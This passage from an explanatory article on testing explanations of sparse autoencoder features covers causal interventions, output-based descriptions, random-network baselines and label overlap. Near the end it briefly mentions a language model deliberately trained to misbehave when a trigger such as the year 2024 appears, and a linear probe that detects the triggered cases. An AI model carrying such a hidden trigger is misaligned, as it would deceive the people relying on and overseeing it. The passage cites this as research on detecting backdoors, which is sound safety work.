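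For the legal feature, raters would judge the same passages against both "legal text" and "formal register", without knowing which was the decoy. The two descriptions would tie on the dataset of leases and chat messages, so the researcher would notice the problem before anyone published the label. But a decoy can only rule out the alternative it describes, so even if "formal register" won, the feature might still track long sentences.

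### Changing the feature

A feature can track legal content perfectly even if the model never uses that feature. Barez and colleagues note that a network's activations can contain information left over from earlier steps that later layers never use. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

Barez and colleagues describe three measures for such experiments. Necessity is the share of performance on a task that is lost when researchers replace the component's activation with a neutral value. If a model completes 60% of legal phrases correctly, but only 45% with the legal feature set to zero, necessity is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25. Sufficiency is the share of performance that remains when researchers neutralise everything except the component. It is usually close to zero for one feature among thousands. Specificity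 divides the effect on the task by the total effect on all tasks tested. If removing the feature lowers accuracy by 15 points on legal phrases and by 5 points on each of two unrelated tasks, specificity is 15/25 = 0.60.

Researchers should compare these numbers with the effect of removing random components. The model may use the feature even if its necessity is zero, because other components may carry the same information.

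Huang and colleagues used a more demanding test, the interchange intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers run the model on this prompt but replace the activations of selected neurons with their activations on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as predicted.

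They tested explanations about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. For each task they swapped a growing share of a layer's neurons, beginning with those whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highest. On most tasks, choosing neurons this way worked about as well as choosing them at random, though number neurons did somewhat better. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

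Activations still give some evidence of use. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated well with the concept did far better than either group. In the first layer, the fifth of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. The concepts were real but spread over hundreds of neurons, and the written explanations were a poor guide to which ones. These results are for neurons in a model from 2019, so they may not hold for SAE features.

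The study's test of activations requires judging whether a phrase such as "the year before 2002" fits the description "years between 2000 and 2003". GPT-3.5 made most of these judgments, and the researchers found over 95% of the resulting sentences valid and removed the ambiguous ones. The interventions on years need no rater, because the answer can be checked directly against 2001. For "legal text", raters would have to read the model's output and judge whether its legal content had changed.

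### Describing a feature by its output

An explanation can also describe what a feature does to the text a model produces. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares the usual method, based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, with two methods based on output. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, to list the tokens the feature promotes. Token change amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a short description.

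To test a description, the researchers had the model continue prompts such as "I think" while they held one feature at a fixed activation, then repeated this with two random features. A machine judge saw the description and the three resulting sets of 12 short texts, and picked the set that matched. For features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total of activations passed from layer to layer), the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with descriptions based on inputs, 57% with vocabulary projection and 55% with token change. Chance was 33%. Input-based descriptions did better at predicting activations, and descriptions that combined input and output information generally did best on both tests.

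One feature is active mainly in sentences about business and finance, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Neither description is wrong. Together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of description for 100 features on which both had passed their tests:

- For 41%, they were similar.
- For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together.
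- For another 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description.
- For 13%, they had no clear relation.

A rater in the output test has to read 36 short texts and notice a theme that may be faint. Unlike most relevance judgments, the task has a correct answer, but three graduate students did worse at it than the machine judge. The output method also works for some features that have no active inputs to show a rater. The researchers used the output descriptions to write prompts, which activated 62% of the supposedly dead features they tested in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLP layers.

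The test is weaker at distinguishing correlated properties because the other two sets of texts come from random features. If amplifying the legal feature only made the model's writing more formal, a judge might still choose that writing over texts about sport and cooking as the match for "legal text". A feature's effects when forced to a high activation may also differ from its effects at ordinary strength.

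Puri and colleagues use a similar score, called faithfulness. They set the feature to several strengths, and a language model judges whether each continuation expresses the explanation. If 10% of continuations express it with the feature set to zero and 55% do at the most effective strength, the score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.50. Because the score uses the most effective strength, it is a generous estimate of the feature's influence.

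### Testing both ends

The agent that Liu and colleagues presented in September 2026 tests its explanations of a feature's inputs and output separately. Its input test is stricter than that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who compared five sentences that fit a description with five unrelated ones. The agent instead compares prompts that fit with near misses, which are prompts just outside the description. An explanation passes only if at least 80% of the prompts that fit activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses do not.

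Of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, 215 passed the tests for both input and output. Only 29% of these had the same meaning for input and output. For 64%, the two meanings differed but were related, as with a feature that is active on "tourism" and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. For the remaining 7%, the two meanings had no evident connection. One of these features is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

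A real legal feature in the middle group is active on legal citations and promotes words such as "amended", "enacted" and "statutes". Neuronpedia's label, "Legislative codes and statutes", reasonably describes both the citations and the promoted words, so a label isn't always misleading when the two differ in meaning. The percentages depend on how finely one divides meanings, and the researchers classified the features themselves with help from a language model.

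Raters would have to judge whether each prompt falls inside or just outside the input explanation, whether the promoted tokens fit the output explanation, and whether the evidence supports the proposed link between the two. They can't make the last judgment by reading passages one at a time, because it is about an argument. The agent usually alters a feature in text that already activates it, which is closer to normal use than steering an unrelated prompt. But a rise in the score for "enacted" doesn't show that the model needs the feature to write about statutes.

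### Good scores for random networks

If a high score meant that researchers had found something the model learned, explanations of an untrained network's features should score badly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They scored explanations of 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

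In many settings, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. For the largest model, the results overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token entered the network as fresh random noise.

The explanations for the random networks can be correct. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "court" and almost nothing else. "The word 'court'" would then be a correct explanation, and human raters would confirm it, even though the network hasn't learned anything about courts.

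Heap and colleagues found signs of a real difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they responded to more abstract properties. Features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something useful from trained models.

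Tests of causal effect need a random baseline too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact but fixed part of the SAE at random values. These partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). Some measures do better, such as the match with concept labels that Klotz and colleagues compute. It separates trained from random SAEs, and it also dropped sharply when they used random activations. In a human study, the simplest precaution would be to mix in features from a random network without telling the raters.

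### One explanation for many features

A correct explanation may also fail to distinguish a feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features from two language models, all labelled by human experts. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 layers. The experts' notes show that some of these were active in algebra and others in scientific text or code.

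Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

The 82% probably isn't typical of SAE features. The labels come from a study of circuits, and nearly all of the most common ones concern singular and plural forms, verbs or pronouns, so the sample contains many related features. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but hasn't tested this. Some overlap is also harmless, since a model may represent the same property in several layers.

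McCann proposes a test that uses similar features as controls. Suppose one feature is active on contracts and another on court rulings, and both have the label "legal text". A rater sees one passage that activates only the contract feature and another that activates only the ruling feature, and decides which fits the explanation better. If the explanation is "legal text", the rater can only guess and the score is about 0.5, whereas with "contracts" it should be close to 1. Each comparison is a preference judgment, so using four pairs for each of eight similar features would take 32 judgments per explanation. McCann hasn't yet tried the test on real features.

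Another proposal, which takes less work, divides an explanation's score by the number of features that share it. This seems too harsh, because "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score even for a feature it describes perfectly. Whether shared labels matter depends on how the explanations are used. Someone looking for features related to law can work with several labeled "legal text", but someone who wants to switch one of them off needs to be able to tell them apart.

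### When describing the inputs is enough

Many uses of a feature don't require a causal claim. Barez and colleagues give the example of a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. A simple linear detector, built from the model's activations on a few unrelated questions and answers, recognised the triggered cases with an AUC of over 0.99. Such a detector can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model itself uses the same information.

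An input explanation can be useful for tasks such as finding legal passages in a large collection or choosing features for a later experiment. It should then describe the feature as one that "activates on legal text", which the judgments support, rather than as "the model's concept of law".

But a detector that relies on a correlated property can fail when the data change. In the example with leases and chat messages, the feature looked like a good detector of legal text, with both rates at 0.90. It would miss 190 of the 200 messages between tenants that discuss their legal rights.
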